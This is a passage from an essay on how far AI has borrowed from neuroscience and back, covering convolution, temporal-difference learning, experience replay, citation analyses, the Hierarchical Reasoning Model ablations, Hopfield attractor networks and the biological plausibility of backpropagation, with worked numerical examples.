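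A defender of NeuroAI can add that weight sharing is a fair approximation. The visual cortex has cells that respond to many different angles at each place in the visual field, so it repeats roughly the same set of detectors. But it has no known way of copying the strength of a synapse from one place to another. If detectors in different places end up alike, it is probably because similar genetic instructions and similar images shaped them.

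Engineers could also have come up with weight sharing without studying the visual cortex. LeCun and colleagues credited the technique to David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, who had used it in 1986 to train a network to tell a T from a C wherever the letter appeared. In the late 1980s Alex Waibel and colleagues shared weights across time in a speech network so that it could recognize a sound whether it came early or late in a recording. Both groups needed a detector that worked in more than one position, which was reason enough to share weights.

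Convolutional networks are still the best evidence for the NeuroAI view of history. The neuroscience came first, Fukushima knew it well and credited it, and the layout he took from it survived into the networks that transformed computer vision after 2012. But that layout was only an outline, and engineers filled in the details to suit their own problem.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning has to handle delayed rewards. A chess program that loses on move 40 may have made its mistake on move 12, and the result alone doesn't show which move was to blame. In temporal-difference learning, the program learns from changes in its own predictions. Suppose it estimates its chance of winning at 0.5 in one position and at 0.9 after the next move. The first estimate was probably too low, and the program can correct it before the game ends. If it moves the earlier estimate a tenth of the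 way towards the later one, the estimate becomes 0.54. In later games, that higher estimate raises the estimates for the positions leading up to it, so over many games, what the program learns about endings comes to affect its estimates for openings.

Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed the method, were also interested in animals. In 1981 and again in 1990, they published a model of classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal such as a tone predicts food. Gershman points out that the two models rest on largely the same experiments, but only the second uses the temporal-difference algorithm, whose logic Sutton and Barto had worked out in between. He argues that if the animal data had been a powerful source of inspiration, they should have found the algorithm in 1981. They found it by working out exactly what problem a learner faces when rewards are delayed, and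 they had a good theory of how the animals learn only after that.

This argument depends on how much the 1981 model lacked, and Sutton and Barto's own account makes the gap look smaller. Their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* describes the model as already based on temporal-difference learning, because it learned from changes between successive predictions. Over the following years they added a general statement of the problem, a method that no longer depended on the details of conditioning, and some mathematical understanding of when it works. These were major additions, but they are closer to developing an idea than to inventing one from nothing.

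The textbook traces the idea partly to the psychology of secondary reinforcers. A dog that regularly hears a click just before it gets food will come to work for the click. The click becomes a reward because it predicts food, much as a good chess position becomes worth reaching because it predicts a win. Sutton and Barto also credit Harry Klopf, a US Air Force researcher who proposed in the 1970s that single neurons seek something like pleasure and avoid something like pain. His proposal drew them into the subject, but it was a guess that nobody had established by experiment.

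The engineer Arthur Samuel had also developed a version of the method. In 1959 he described a program that learned to play checkers by adjusting its evaluation of a position to agree better with its evaluation of later positions. According to Sutton and Barto, Samuel made no reference to animal learning.

How much reinforcement learning owes to neuroscience depends on what counts as neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues, who list it among neuroscience's contributions to AI, include psychology and the study of behaviour. On that definition they have a good case, since Sutton and Barto took both a question and a strong hint from experiments on animals. But the usual argument for NeuroAI is for studying brains by recording from cells and mapping their connections, and such research contributed very little to reinforcement learning. The evidence linking Sutton and Barto's algorithm to dopamine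 came only in the 1990s, when the algorithm was already in use.

### Experience replay

DeepMind became famous for a program that learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. The program relied on a technique called experience replay. Successive moments of a game are very alike, so a network that learns only from what it has just seen might spend a minute adjusting its weights to suit one corner of a maze and lose what it had learned about the others. To avoid this, the program stored its last million steps of play and trained on small random samples from them. It drew 32 stored steps for every four new ones, so it used each step about eight times on average.

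In DeepMind's own tests on the game Breakout, the full program scored about 317 points, and a version without replay scored about 10.

Hassabis and colleagues wrote in 2017 that theories of how the brain's memory systems interact had directly inspired experience replay. In the most important of these theories, from 1995, McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly and so can fit new memories in among old ones. A year earlier, McNaughton and Matthew Wilson had reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus that fired together while the rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept.

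The engineering technique is older than both papers. Long-Ji Lin, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced experience replay by that name in the early 1990s for simulated creatures that had to find food and avoid enemies. Lin argued that it is wasteful to use an experience once and throw it away, especially if it is rare or if getting it involved damage. DeepMind's first paper on its Atari program, in 2013, cited Lin for the method. The version published in *Nature* in 2015 called replay "biologically inspired" and cited neuroscientists alongside Lin.

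The dates don't completely settle the matter, because ideas about the hippocampus predate the best recordings. In 1971 Marr suggested that the hippocampus holds memories temporarily before the cortex reorganizes them, and in 1989 Constantine Pavlides and Jonathan Winson found that individual hippocampal cells active while a rat was awake were more active when it slept afterwards. Lin's argument, however, did not depend on any of this work.

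The best case for NeuroAI here rests on DeepMind's decision to use replay rather than on Lin's invention of it. In 2013 engineers had many half-forgotten techniques to choose from. Hassabis had studied the hippocampus for his doctorate and had good reason to think that replay was important. If that is why his company tried it, neuroscience helped engineers choose the right technique from those they already had. This is close to the use of neuroscience that Gershman recommends, but it is very hard to verify, since a list of references doesn't show why someone tried one technique before another.

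As with convolution, the engineers changed the part of replay that mattered to them. DeepMind's program draws past steps at random to break up their sequence, whereas a rat's hippocampus often replays a whole path in sequence, sped up many times and sometimes backwards. Neuroscientists have since borrowed from engineers to explain those sequences. In 2018 Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed that a rat replays whichever places would most improve its later choices, a principle related to a method engineers published in 1993 for deciding what a computer should update first.

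### Counting citations

Three famous cases are a small sample, chosen because they make good stories. A citation analysis is much broader because it counts how often papers in one field cite papers in the other. Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra, published one in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (October 2026). He found that the connection between the fields is growing but narrow. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts.

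The three cases above fit this pattern well. Engineers borrowed ideas about simple and complex cells, conditioning and memory replay, all of which were in the scientific literature by the mid-1990s. Duarte adds that AI's recent achievements "owe neuroscience surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles". He wants researchers to strengthen the connection between the two fields.

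A field that mainly supplies another with tools may not be changing how people in that field think. A neuroscientist who uses an image-recognition program to track a mouse's paws has borrowed a tool, much as a biologist borrows a microscope, and needn't believe that the mouse's brain resembles the program. This also matters for the critics' argument, because borrowed tools bring fewer assumptions about the brain than borrowed concepts do. If most of what neuroscience borrows from AI is tools, then most of the borrowing is not the kind that Brette complains about.

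According to The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page, two published commentaries dispute what Duarte's analysis means. One argues that the rising absolute number of neuro-inspired AI papers shows substantial influence, and that many design choices in current AI tools resemble properties people attribute to the brain. The other argues that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence, and proposes tracing it through the people who carried ideas from one field to the other.

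To illustrate the point about absolute numbers with invented figures, suppose that AI researchers publish 10,000 papers one year, 1,000 of which draw on neuroscience, and 100,000 papers ten years later, 3,000 of which do. The number has tripled, but the share has fallen from 10 per cent to 3. The number is relevant to whether neuroscience still supplies AI with ideas, and the share to whether AI depends on neuroscience. The remark about parallels is weaker evidence of influence, since a property that people merely attribute to the brain may have come from engineering.

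Citations miss the influence of a researcher's training. Hinton took his first degree in experimental psychology, and his later papers do not cite whatever he absorbed there. But this kind of influence is almost impossible to measure, because a researcher trained in both fields may have got a particular idea from either or from neither. Citations can also overstate influence. Anyone who counts references would record DeepMind's 2015 paper as a case of replay crossing from neuroscience to AI, even though DeepMind had cited Lin for the same method two years earlier.

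In *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025), the sociologist of science Sylvain Fontaine made a much larger study of how AI has spread into neuroscience. Fontaine collected 855,691 papers published in 421 neuroscience journals between 1970 and 2020. About 3 per cent of them (26,374) mention AI in the title or abstract. A language model turned each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers with similar content got similar lists. Fontaine used these lists to place the papers on a two-dimensional map, divided the map into nine regions, and followed the citations within and between them.

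The map shows AI and neuroscience continuing to grow together, contrary to complaints that the two have drifted apart. But since the 1990s the growth has been strongest in research on neurodegenerative diseases, where researchers have large, complicated clinical datasets to analyse. AI methods developed in one area of neuroscience also tended to stay there. Both findings fit Duarte's picture of AI as a supplier of tools.

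Fontaine's data can't be used to answer the question in the other direction, since they contain no AI journals. They also leave out papers with fewer than ten citations and conference proceedings, where AI researchers publish much of their work. The data end in 2020, before language models became common tools in laboratories.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Historians can't test how AI would have developed in the 1980s without Hubel and Wiesel, but researchers can remove the brain-inspired part of a new model and measure what changes. They did this in 2025 with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence had presented as inspired by the brain.

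The model has two connected modules, based on the idea that some brain regions work slowly on general plans while others work quickly on details. The fast module updates its state several times, then the slow module uses the result to update once and guide the fast module's next round of updates. Wang and colleagues reported that activity in the trained slow module varied along about three times as many dimensions as activity in the fast one, and compared this with a similar difference between regions of the mouse cortex.

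The results attracted a lot of attention because the model was small. It had 27 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the leading language models, and was trained on about 1,000 examples. Its main test was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Wang and colleagues reported scores of 40 per cent on the first version of the test and 5 per cent on the much harder second version.

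ARC Prize, which runs the test, checked the model on its private puzzles. The scores were lower, at 32 and 2 per cent, but the first was still impressive for such a small model. ARC Prize then examined the model's components one at a time.

ARC Prize first tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's two modules by replacing them with an ordinary transformer of about the same size. The score stayed within about 5 percentage points, although nobody had tuned the transformer for the task. The hierarchy, which gave the model its name and its connection with the brain, made little difference to the score.

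Wang and colleagues had only briefly described an outer loop that mattered far more. After the modules produce an answer, the model feeds its state back in and runs them again, up to 16 times. During training, it compares its answer with the correct one after every pass and adjusts its weights. Adding a second pass raised the score by 13 percentage points.

The model's score also depended on its training examples. ARC-AGI allows a model to train on the sample pairs that come with each test puzzle. When ARC Prize trained the model on those pairs alone, it still scored 31 per cent on the public puzzles, compared with 41 per cent when it also trained on other puzzles. Most of its success therefore came from practising on sample pairs from the puzzles it had to solve. It also needed altered copies of each puzzle, made by rotating or reflecting the grids or swapping the colours. Wang and colleagues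 had used 1,000 copies of each puzzle, but 300 did nearly as well.

Two months later Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, took the simplification further with the Tiny Recursive Model. Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the biological argument and interpreted the two states as the current answer and a scratchpad for working out how to improve it. A single network with two layers and 7 million weights updates both.

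| | Weights | ARC-AGI-1, public puzzles | ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's check | ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40% | 5% | 32% | 2% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% | 40% | 6% |

Jolicoeur-Martineau also tested the parts separately on very hard sudoku puzzles. The new model solved 87 per cent of them and the old one 55 per cent. Restoring the old model's two separate networks, which were inspired by the brain, reduced the new model's score to 82 per cent. Restoring the old model's training shortcut, which carries the error back through only the last step of the calculation instead of all of them, reduced it to 57 per cent. Wang and colleagues had chosen the shortcut partly to save memory, but had also defended it as closer to how the cortex might learn.

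The part that worked, repeatedly revising an answer, is too common a method to be good evidence of a debt to the brain. It may resemble the brain, which is full of loops, but mathematicians have also used it for thousands of years. For example, one can estimate the square root of 10 by guessing 3, dividing 10 by 3 to get 3.333, and averaging the two to get 3.167. Repeating these steps with 3.167 gives 3.1623, which is correct to four decimal places.

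These tests undermine an inference that readers of the original paper could easily make, that the model did well *because* it resembled the brain. ARC Prize needed only a replacement part and some computer time to check this. The model's similarity to mouse cortex could not replace that comparison, since it showed only that the two modules had come to differ, not that the difference helped. For most of AI's earlier successes, nobody ran such a comparison before crediting the brain. The tests cover two small models and a few kinds of puzzle, and they don't show whether the brain is divided into slow and fast modules. Such a division might still prove useful in a robot, which has to act at several speeds at once.

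### The word "neuron" inside AI research

AI researchers took the word "neuron" along with the idea, and the word has affected how they study their own machines. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. Many began with single artificial neurons, much as Hubel and Wiesel began with single cells. They looked for the inputs that activated each neuron most. Some neurons had clear functions, such as detecting curves, but others were puzzling. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described a neuron in an image network that responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars.

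A popular explanation is that networks store more concepts than they have units. Suppose two units have to represent three concepts, only one of which is present at a time. The network could represent the first by the activities (1, 0), the second by (−0.5, 0.87) and the third by (−0.5, −0.87). To test for a concept, it multiplies each unit's current activity by that unit's value in the concept's pattern and adds the results. The concept that is present scores about 1 and the others about −0.5, so the network can tell them apart. But the first unit doesn't stand for any one concept, because it helps represent all three.

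If networks worked mainly like this, single units would be the wrong thing to study. Researchers therefore trained other networks to represent the activity of many units as a longer list of features, most of them zero at any moment. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic used this method to turn the activity of 512 units in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, and people found the features much easier to understand than the units.

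In November 2026, this history led to a complaint that the word "neuron" had misled interpretability researchers. The complaint is reasonable, because someone who hears that a network consists of neurons may expect each one to be a natural object with its own function, like a cell. A unit in a network is only one number in a long list, and calling it a neuron is no reason to think that the number means anything by itself.

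But Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that single units are mostly understandable after all. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the units in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. For example, a unit whose activation rises for French text and falls for computer code would have one function in each direction, though a researcher who counted both directions together might conclude that it mixes unrelated functions. Anthropic reported separately in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a unit rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

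The two results differ, because a unit could have several jobs across different kinds of text but do only one at a time. That would fit Anthropic's finding but not Cammarata's. Cammarata's figure is also an estimate for one model. Still, if both results hold up, researchers gave up on single units too early, and the complaint about the word is at most half right. People who took the word literally and expected units to have functions would have been closer to the truth than those who dismissed that expectation as a confusion with biology.

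They would have been right, but for a reason that has little to do with cells and would hold even if McCulloch and Pitts had called their units "gates". In the formula for an artificial neuron, the weighted sum can mix the inputs in any direction, but the nonlinear function f acts on each unit separately. Suppose two units have sums of 1 and −1, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is (1, 0). Along axes turned by 45 degrees, the same sums become (1.41, 0). Applying f there changes nothing, and turning the axes back gives (1, −1) again. So f treats the units differently from any other way of dividing up the activity, and because of that difference a unit can acquire its own role during training.

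## Memory as an energy landscape: a physics model applied to the brain

Neuroscientists who study memory sometimes picture it as a hilly landscape, with a valley for each memory and brain activity as a ball that rolls into the nearest one. The picture comes from a network that John Hopfield published in 1982. He connected many model neurons, each as simple as McCulloch and Pitts's, in loops and analysed the network with mathematics physicists had developed for magnets. Other researchers then applied these ideas to real brains. This is a good test of the critics' complaint because one of the network's assumptions is plainly false of brains, yet experimenters have been able to test some of the ideas that grew out of it.

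Engineers can plan a large computer from small circuits they understand, but "evolution has no such plan", as Hopfield (1982) pointed out in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*. He asked whether useful computation might instead arise spontaneously in a large collection of similar cells, as magnetism does in a large collection of atoms.

The computation Hopfield had in mind was recall from a fragment. An ordinary computer finds an item in memory by its address, but a person can often recall a whole memory from part of it. Hopfield's example was a reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. A good memory should produce the full reference from "Vannier, (1941)", despite the misspelling.

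### A memory in three units

Each unit in the network is either active (+1) or silent (−1). Hopfield used 1 and 0, but +1 and −1 make the arithmetic easier. The weight wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection to unit i from unit j. To store a pattern, one sets each weight to the product of the two units' values in that pattern, so units that agree get a weight of 1 and units that disagree get −1. For the pattern (1, 1, −1), this gives

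w₁₂ = 1, w₁₃ = −1, w₂₃ = −1

with the same weights in the opposite direction. The rule is Hebbian, and each weight depends only on the two units it connects, so nothing has to oversee the whole network.

To recall the pattern, the network updates one unit at a time. The unit adds up its weighted inputs and becomes 1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the total is zero, it stays as it is. Hopfield gave every state of the network an energy,

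E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

where sᵢ is the value of unit i and the sum counts each pair of units once. The stored pattern has energy −(1 + 1 + 1) = −3. Flipping the third unit gives (1, 1, 1), whose energy is −(1 − 1 − 1) = 1. The third unit's input is now −1 − 1 = −2, so at its next update it returns to −1 and restores the pattern. The other two units have inputs of zero and stay put.

The mirror image, (−1, −1, 1), also has energy −3, so the network has stored a second, unintended pattern. The other six states all have energy 1.

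A network stores several patterns by adding up the weights for each, but the patterns interfere with one another if there are too many. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, the network almost always recalled five patterns perfectly. With 15 patterns, about half came back with fewer than five errors, and the rest turned into something quite different. Physicists later put the limit at about 0.14 patterns per unit, beyond which recall collapses. In *Nobel honors for John Hopfield, who ushered attractor dynamics into neuroscience*, Kleinfeld (2024) shows a network of 40,000 units, which has a limit of about 5,600 patterns, restoring one of 1,000 stored images from an incomplete version.

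The word "energy" is a metaphor. In the example, the two lowest states have the same E even though one has two active units and the other has one, whereas a real brain spends energy on activity. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) also uses the word "metaphorically" when it introduces the valleys. But the formula is exact, and Hopfield used it to prove a result about the network.

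### What the proof needs

If a unit with total input hᵢ changes by Δsᵢ, the energy changes by −hᵢΔsᵢ. Any change moves the unit towards the sign of its input, so hᵢ and Δsᵢ have the same sign and the energy falls. In the example, both are −2, so the energy drops by 4, from 1 to −3. A network of N units has only 2ᴺ states, so its energy can't keep falling for ever, and the network must settle.

The formula for E has only one weight for each pair of units, so the proof works only if each connection is equally strong in both directions. Real synapses carry signals one way, and a cell that receives a connection may send back a weaker one or none. Kleinfeld calls symmetry "an unreasonable assumption for brain circuits", though he adds that matching connections are more common than chance would predict.

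A network of two units is enough to show what can go wrong. Let w₁₂ = 1 and w₂₁ = −1, so that unit 1 copies unit 2 while unit 2 does the opposite of unit 1. Starting from (1, 1) and updating unit 2 first, the network goes through

(1, 1) → (1, −1) → (−1, −1) → (−1, 1) → (1, 1)

and repeats this for ever. No energy function can exist for this network, because the energy would have to fall at every step and yet be back at its starting value after four. The arrangement is not exotic either. It is what results when an excitatory cell and an inhibitory cell connect to each other. According to Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, large networks with strong, unequal connections typically run in cycles or behave chaotically.

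Hopfield had proved his result only for what he called a "special case", so he ran simulations to see how much the result depended on it. He gave 30 units random weights that differed in the two directions. For one such set of weights, 50 random starting states led to only two or three end states. Networks of this kind most often settled, but occasionally they alternated between two states or wandered within a small region. When he stored memories in a network whose pairs of units were connected in only one direction, it made more errors but still had stable states.

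So a network can settle without symmetry, even though the proof doesn't cover that case. But these simulations were small and don't establish that the cortex settles. In *Moving boundaries*, the physicist Bialek (2024) describes the assumption of symmetry as a step backwards that allowed Hopfield to make progress, and argues that the concepts it produced outlasted the model.

### From valleys to grooves

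The most important of these concepts is the attractor, a state or set of states to which activity returns after a small disturbance. An attractor doesn't require an energy function, so experimenters can look for one in a brain without assuming that its synapses are symmetric. In the 1970s, Shun-ichi Amari and others had studied networks similar to Hopfield's, but Hopfield tied them to the physics of magnets.

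Each memory in Hopfield's network is a separate point. Theorists later joined such points into lines, rings and sheets so that a network could hold a continuous quantity, such as a direction. A ring works like a circular groove with a ball in it. The ball rolls back if pushed up the side but stays where it stops if pushed along the groove, so its position can serve as a memory of the last push.

Khona and Fiete describe what experimenters should find if a circuit works this way. Its activity should keep to a small set of patterns and return there quickly after a disturbance. The same set should persist without guidance from the senses, as in darkness or sleep. Khona and Fiete consider this persistence the crucial test, because simple inputs could keep a circuit's activity simple even if the circuit had no attractor of its own.

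### The fly's compass

A fruit fly has a ring of "compass" neurons in the middle of its brain. At any moment one patch of the ring is active, and this bump of activity moves around it as the fly turns. Neurons with similar preferred directions excite one another and inhibit the rest, which keeps the bump together. Theorists proposed such a ring for the sense of direction in the 1990s, and in 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman reported evidence for it in the fly.

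In a circuit with infinitely many neurons, the bottom of the groove would be level and the bump could rest anywhere. The fly's circuit has few neurons, so theorists expected the groove to have dips. If the dips were 60 degrees apart, for instance, a bump left at 20 degrees would slide to 0, and the fly's estimate of its heading would be off by 20 degrees.

Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, looked for this drift. They imaged the compass neurons of head-fixed flies walking on a floating ball in darkness. Whenever a fly stopped for more than 0.3 seconds, they compared the bump's position at the beginning and end of the stop. The bump mostly stayed where it was, sometimes for several seconds, and showed no sign of drifting towards a few favoured directions.

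Noorman and colleagues then returned to the mathematics and found that a small network can have a level groove after all, if the excitation between neighbours has exactly the right strength. A network of N neurons has N − 3 such strengths, so one with six neurons has three. However, noise or small errors in tuning easily upset the groove. The recordings don't establish that the fly's circuit is tuned this way. The energy landscape was still useful here because it gave a definite prediction that turned out to be wrong.

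The landscape describes this model well only while the fly stands still, when symmetric connections hold the bump in place. When the fly turns, the compass needs asymmetric connections, which Hopfield's proof excludes, to push the bump along. If the fly kept turning, the bump would go round and round like the two-unit network above, and no energy function could keep decreasing around a loop that returns to its starting point.

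The same kind of attractor can arise from different wiring. In *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020) modelled the head direction circuits of the fly and the locust, which have different connections. Both could work as ring attractors, but the fly's responded faster and the locust's tolerated more noise.

### Grid cells on a torus

Grid cells whose firing places have the same spacing form a module. If the spacing is 60 centimetres, the whole module returns to its starting state when a rat has walked 60 centimetres along either of two axes of the grid. The map wraps around like the screen of a video game in which a character who leaves on the right reappears on the left, and one who leaves at the top reappears at the bottom. Joining the opposite edges of such a map produces a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Models that treat grid cells as an attractor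 network predict that a module's activity will stay on a torus whatever the animal is doing.

Testing this requires recording from many cells at once. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded 7,671 cells in three rats and identified six modules. They treated the activity at each moment as a point in a high-dimensional space and used a method that counts the holes in a cloud of points. A torus is a single piece with two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. Activity in all six modules had these features while the rats searched for food in an open box, and they were clearer than in any of 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

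That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because cells that fire in the same repeating pattern will trace out a torus as the rat explores, whatever makes them fire. The shape could therefore come from their inputs. The recordings during sleep are stronger evidence because a sleeping rat isn't exploring. Gardner and colleagues found the torus in five of the six modules during REM sleep, the stage associated with dreaming, and in four during slow-wave sleep. Cells also kept their places on it. The correlation between maps of where a cell fired on the torus awake and asleep averaged about 0.8, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data.

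One of the exceptions had only 72 usable cells, which may have been too few. In the other, the torus appeared in slow-wave sleep once Gardner and colleagues analysed only the cells that fire in bursts. Place cells in the hippocampus don't keep their relationships through sleep in this way, which counts against the theory that grid cells simply inherit their pattern from place cells. Gardner and colleagues conclude that connections among the grid cells keep the activity on the torus, but they don't rule out that outside inputs contribute.

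Later work has both supported and complicated the finding. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports the torus in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed. Their movement had only one dimension, so it can't easily explain two-dimensional activity. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) found that brain rhythms play a key part in making the torus appear in the data. Hopfield's 1982 network has no rhythms, though he later suggested that evolution might make use of such quirks. A grid pattern also doesn't reveal which network produced it. In the simulations of *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, attractors with different geometries produced similar-looking grids. Artificial networks trained to navigate can also develop grid-like units.

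### Disturbing the activity

The fly and rat recordings just described only observed neural activity. Khona and Fiete describe a more direct test in mice that had learned to wait about a second after a cue before making one of two responses. During the wait, activity in a region that prepares movements headed towards one of two states. When experimenters disturbed this activity, it either recovered or jumped to the other state, and after a jump the mouse made the wrong response. This is good evidence for two separate attractors that the animal's behaviour depends on.

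Experimenters have also pushed activity in two directions in the mouse hypothalamus, where they had identified an approximate line attractor. *Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture* recounts that a push along the line moved the activity to a new position, while after a push off the line it drifted back. A ball in a groove would move the same way, but activity could persist for a long time without doing so.

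Other proposed attractors have less support. Khona and Fiete doubt that the edge-detecting cells of the visual cortex form a ring attractor, because moving a bump of activity along a ring is slow and vision has to be fast. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* reports that activity keeps changing during each trial while an animal works out which choice is now better, which doesn't fit a simple line attractor.

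### Remembering a smell

Kleinfeld mentions the criticism that attractor models have matched the brain only in simple cases such as heading, which takes one number to describe, and position, which takes two. Hopfield's network was meant to store many arbitrary patterns, which is harder. Khona and Fiete found that the evidence for more than two separate attractors in a circuit is less direct than the evidence for rings and sheets.

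The part of the brain that processes smells seemed a promising place to look for attractors, because its neurons have many connections with one another and theorists had proposed that learning an odour creates an attractor for it. Hu, Temiz and colleagues (2026), in *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network*, tested this in zebrafish. They trained 25 young fish to tell apart two odours, only one of which came with food, then removed their brains and imaged the smell area.

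Responses in the smell area varied more from trial to trial than the signals arriving from the olfactory bulb, and the variation grew while the odour was present. If the area had an attractor for each odour, its responses should have varied less than those signals, because different versions of the same input would end up in the same valley. Activity also faded quickly once the input stopped, whereas attractors should have kept it going for a while. When Hu and colleagues used light to switch on inhibitory cells that silenced the input, the voltage of neurons in the area decayed with a time constant of about 65 milliseconds, a rate that would leave only 5 per cent after 200 milliseconds. A single neuron's membrane loses its charge almost as slowly, with a time constant of about 52 milliseconds, so the network did little to prolong the activity.

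Learning had instead moved the activity for the trained odours further from the activity for other odours, and fish with better-separated activity were better at telling the odours apart. Hu and colleagues did not find the valleys that the theory had led them to expect after learning. They don't rule out attractors altogether, since small groups of cells stayed active for longer.

Attractors are much easier to find in a model. *Dense and distributed neuropeptide network in the nerve net of Hydra vulgaris* credits Hopfield with showing that densely looped networks can have several stable states, and reports "strong evidence" of two in *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal. That evidence comes from simulating a simplified version of the animal's chemical signalling network, not from recording its activity. Such networks often have attractors, so the simulation is a reason to look for them in *Hydra*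 itself, and the zebrafish experiment shows why that check is still needed.

### The Nobel Prize

Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *They trained artificial neural networks using physics*, 2024). The Academy recognized Hopfield's network as a method for storing and reconstructing patterns, not as an explanation of how brains remember.

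Hinton and his colleagues turned Hopfield's network into the Boltzmann machine, which adds randomness and hidden units so that it can learn what a whole class of examples has in common. Hinton later used a simpler version to help train networks with many layers. Engineers have since replaced that method, and Bialek describes today's language models as very far from either man's early network. He thinks engineers might have developed ChatGPT without those networks, although both contributed to its actual development.

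## Whether the brain learns by backpropagation

Engineers train nearly all large artificial neural networks by backpropagation, and since the 1980s theorists have asked whether the brain does something similar. Crick warned that a network's performance could not answer this question, and Jordan thought the method had taken engineers further from real neurons. But brains also face the problem that backpropagation solves, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. A tennis serve depends on synapses in many successive groups of neurons, and after a bad serve the brain needs to work out which of those synapses should change.

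### What the first synapse would have to know

Take a chain of three linear units, in which an input x drives a hidden unit h, which drives an output y:

h = w₁x, y = w₂h

Let x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2. The hidden activity is then 0.5 and the output is 1. If the target is 2, the error, output minus target, is −1. Training reduces L = ½(y − 2)², and backpropagation computes how fast L would rise if each weight increased:

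∂L/∂w₂ = error × h = −1 × 0.5 = −0.5

∂L/∂w₁ = error × w₂ × x = −1 × 2 × 1 = −2

Both gradients are negative, so both weights should go up. If each rises by a tenth of the size of its gradient, w₂ becomes 2.05 and w₁ becomes 0.7, and the output improves from 1 to 1.435.

The change in the second synapse's strength depends on the error and the activity arriving at that synapse. The change in the first synapse's strength also depends on w₂, the strength of a synapse on another cell. A computer program looks this number up, but there is no obvious way for the information to reach the first synapse. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, credit Stephen Grossberg with naming this the weight transport problem.

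In 1989 Crick objected on anatomical grounds that backpropagation, taken literally, seems to require information to travel rapidly back along the axon from each of its output synapses. Axons carry material backwards, but Lillicrap and colleagues note that this transport is orders of magnitude slower than the signals going forwards. A second set of neurons could carry the error signal instead, but their connections would have to copy the strengths of the forward ones. Many brain areas connect in both directions, but nobody has found such precise copies.

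Critics have raised several other objections:

- Real synapses are thought to change according to the activity of the two cells they join. In backpropagation, a change in one layer depends on activity in all the later ones.
- The backward pass can't start until the forward pass has finished, and the network has to store all its activities in the meantime. Notes on a lecture by Ajemian, Holmes (2019), in *Ajemian detangles neural nets*, contrast this "global lockstep coordination" with brains, which are mostly local and asynchronous.
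- To train a network with loops, engineers keep a record of its successive states and work back through them in reverse order.
- In an ordinary artificial network the error signals leave the units' activity alone. In a living brain, signals that guide learning also affect how neurons fire.
- An artificial neuron can have positive weights to some units and negative weights to others, whereas a real neuron generally either excites or inhibits the cells it contacts.
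- Someone has to supply the target.

Some of these objections are less serious than they look. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) reports that networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units can learn as efficiently as ordinary ones if the inhibition keeps the excitatory signals within a standard range. An animal can also get a target to learn from without a teacher, by comparing what it expected to sense with what it then senses.

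The brain could avoid weight transport by broadcasting one signal to every neuron, such as a pulse of some chemical after a success. Each synapse could then vary a little at random and keep the changes that tend to precede success. This works, but learning slows badly as the network grows. If 10,000 neurons fluctuate independently and matter equally, each accounts for only 0.01 per cent of the variation in the outcome, compared with 10 per cent in a network of ten, and detecting its effect takes a great many trials. So theorists kept looking for ways to give each neuron its own signal.

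### Random feedback

Lillicrap and colleagues found that the backward signal doesn't have to pass through a copy of w₂. In their method, feedback alignment, the error reaches the hidden unit through a separate connection with a fixed random weight. If that weight is 1.5, the signal for the first synapse is −1 × 1.5 = −1.5 instead of −2. The synapse still gets stronger, and the output after one update is 1.33 instead of 1.435.

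With more hidden units, some of the random weights will have the wrong sign. Suppose two hidden units have output weights of 2 and 1, and random feedback weights of 1.5 and −0.5. The synapse onto the second unit then changes in the wrong direction. But (2, 1) and (1.5, −0.5), drawn as arrows, are only 45 degrees apart, and small changes of this kind reduce the error whenever the angle is below 90 degrees.

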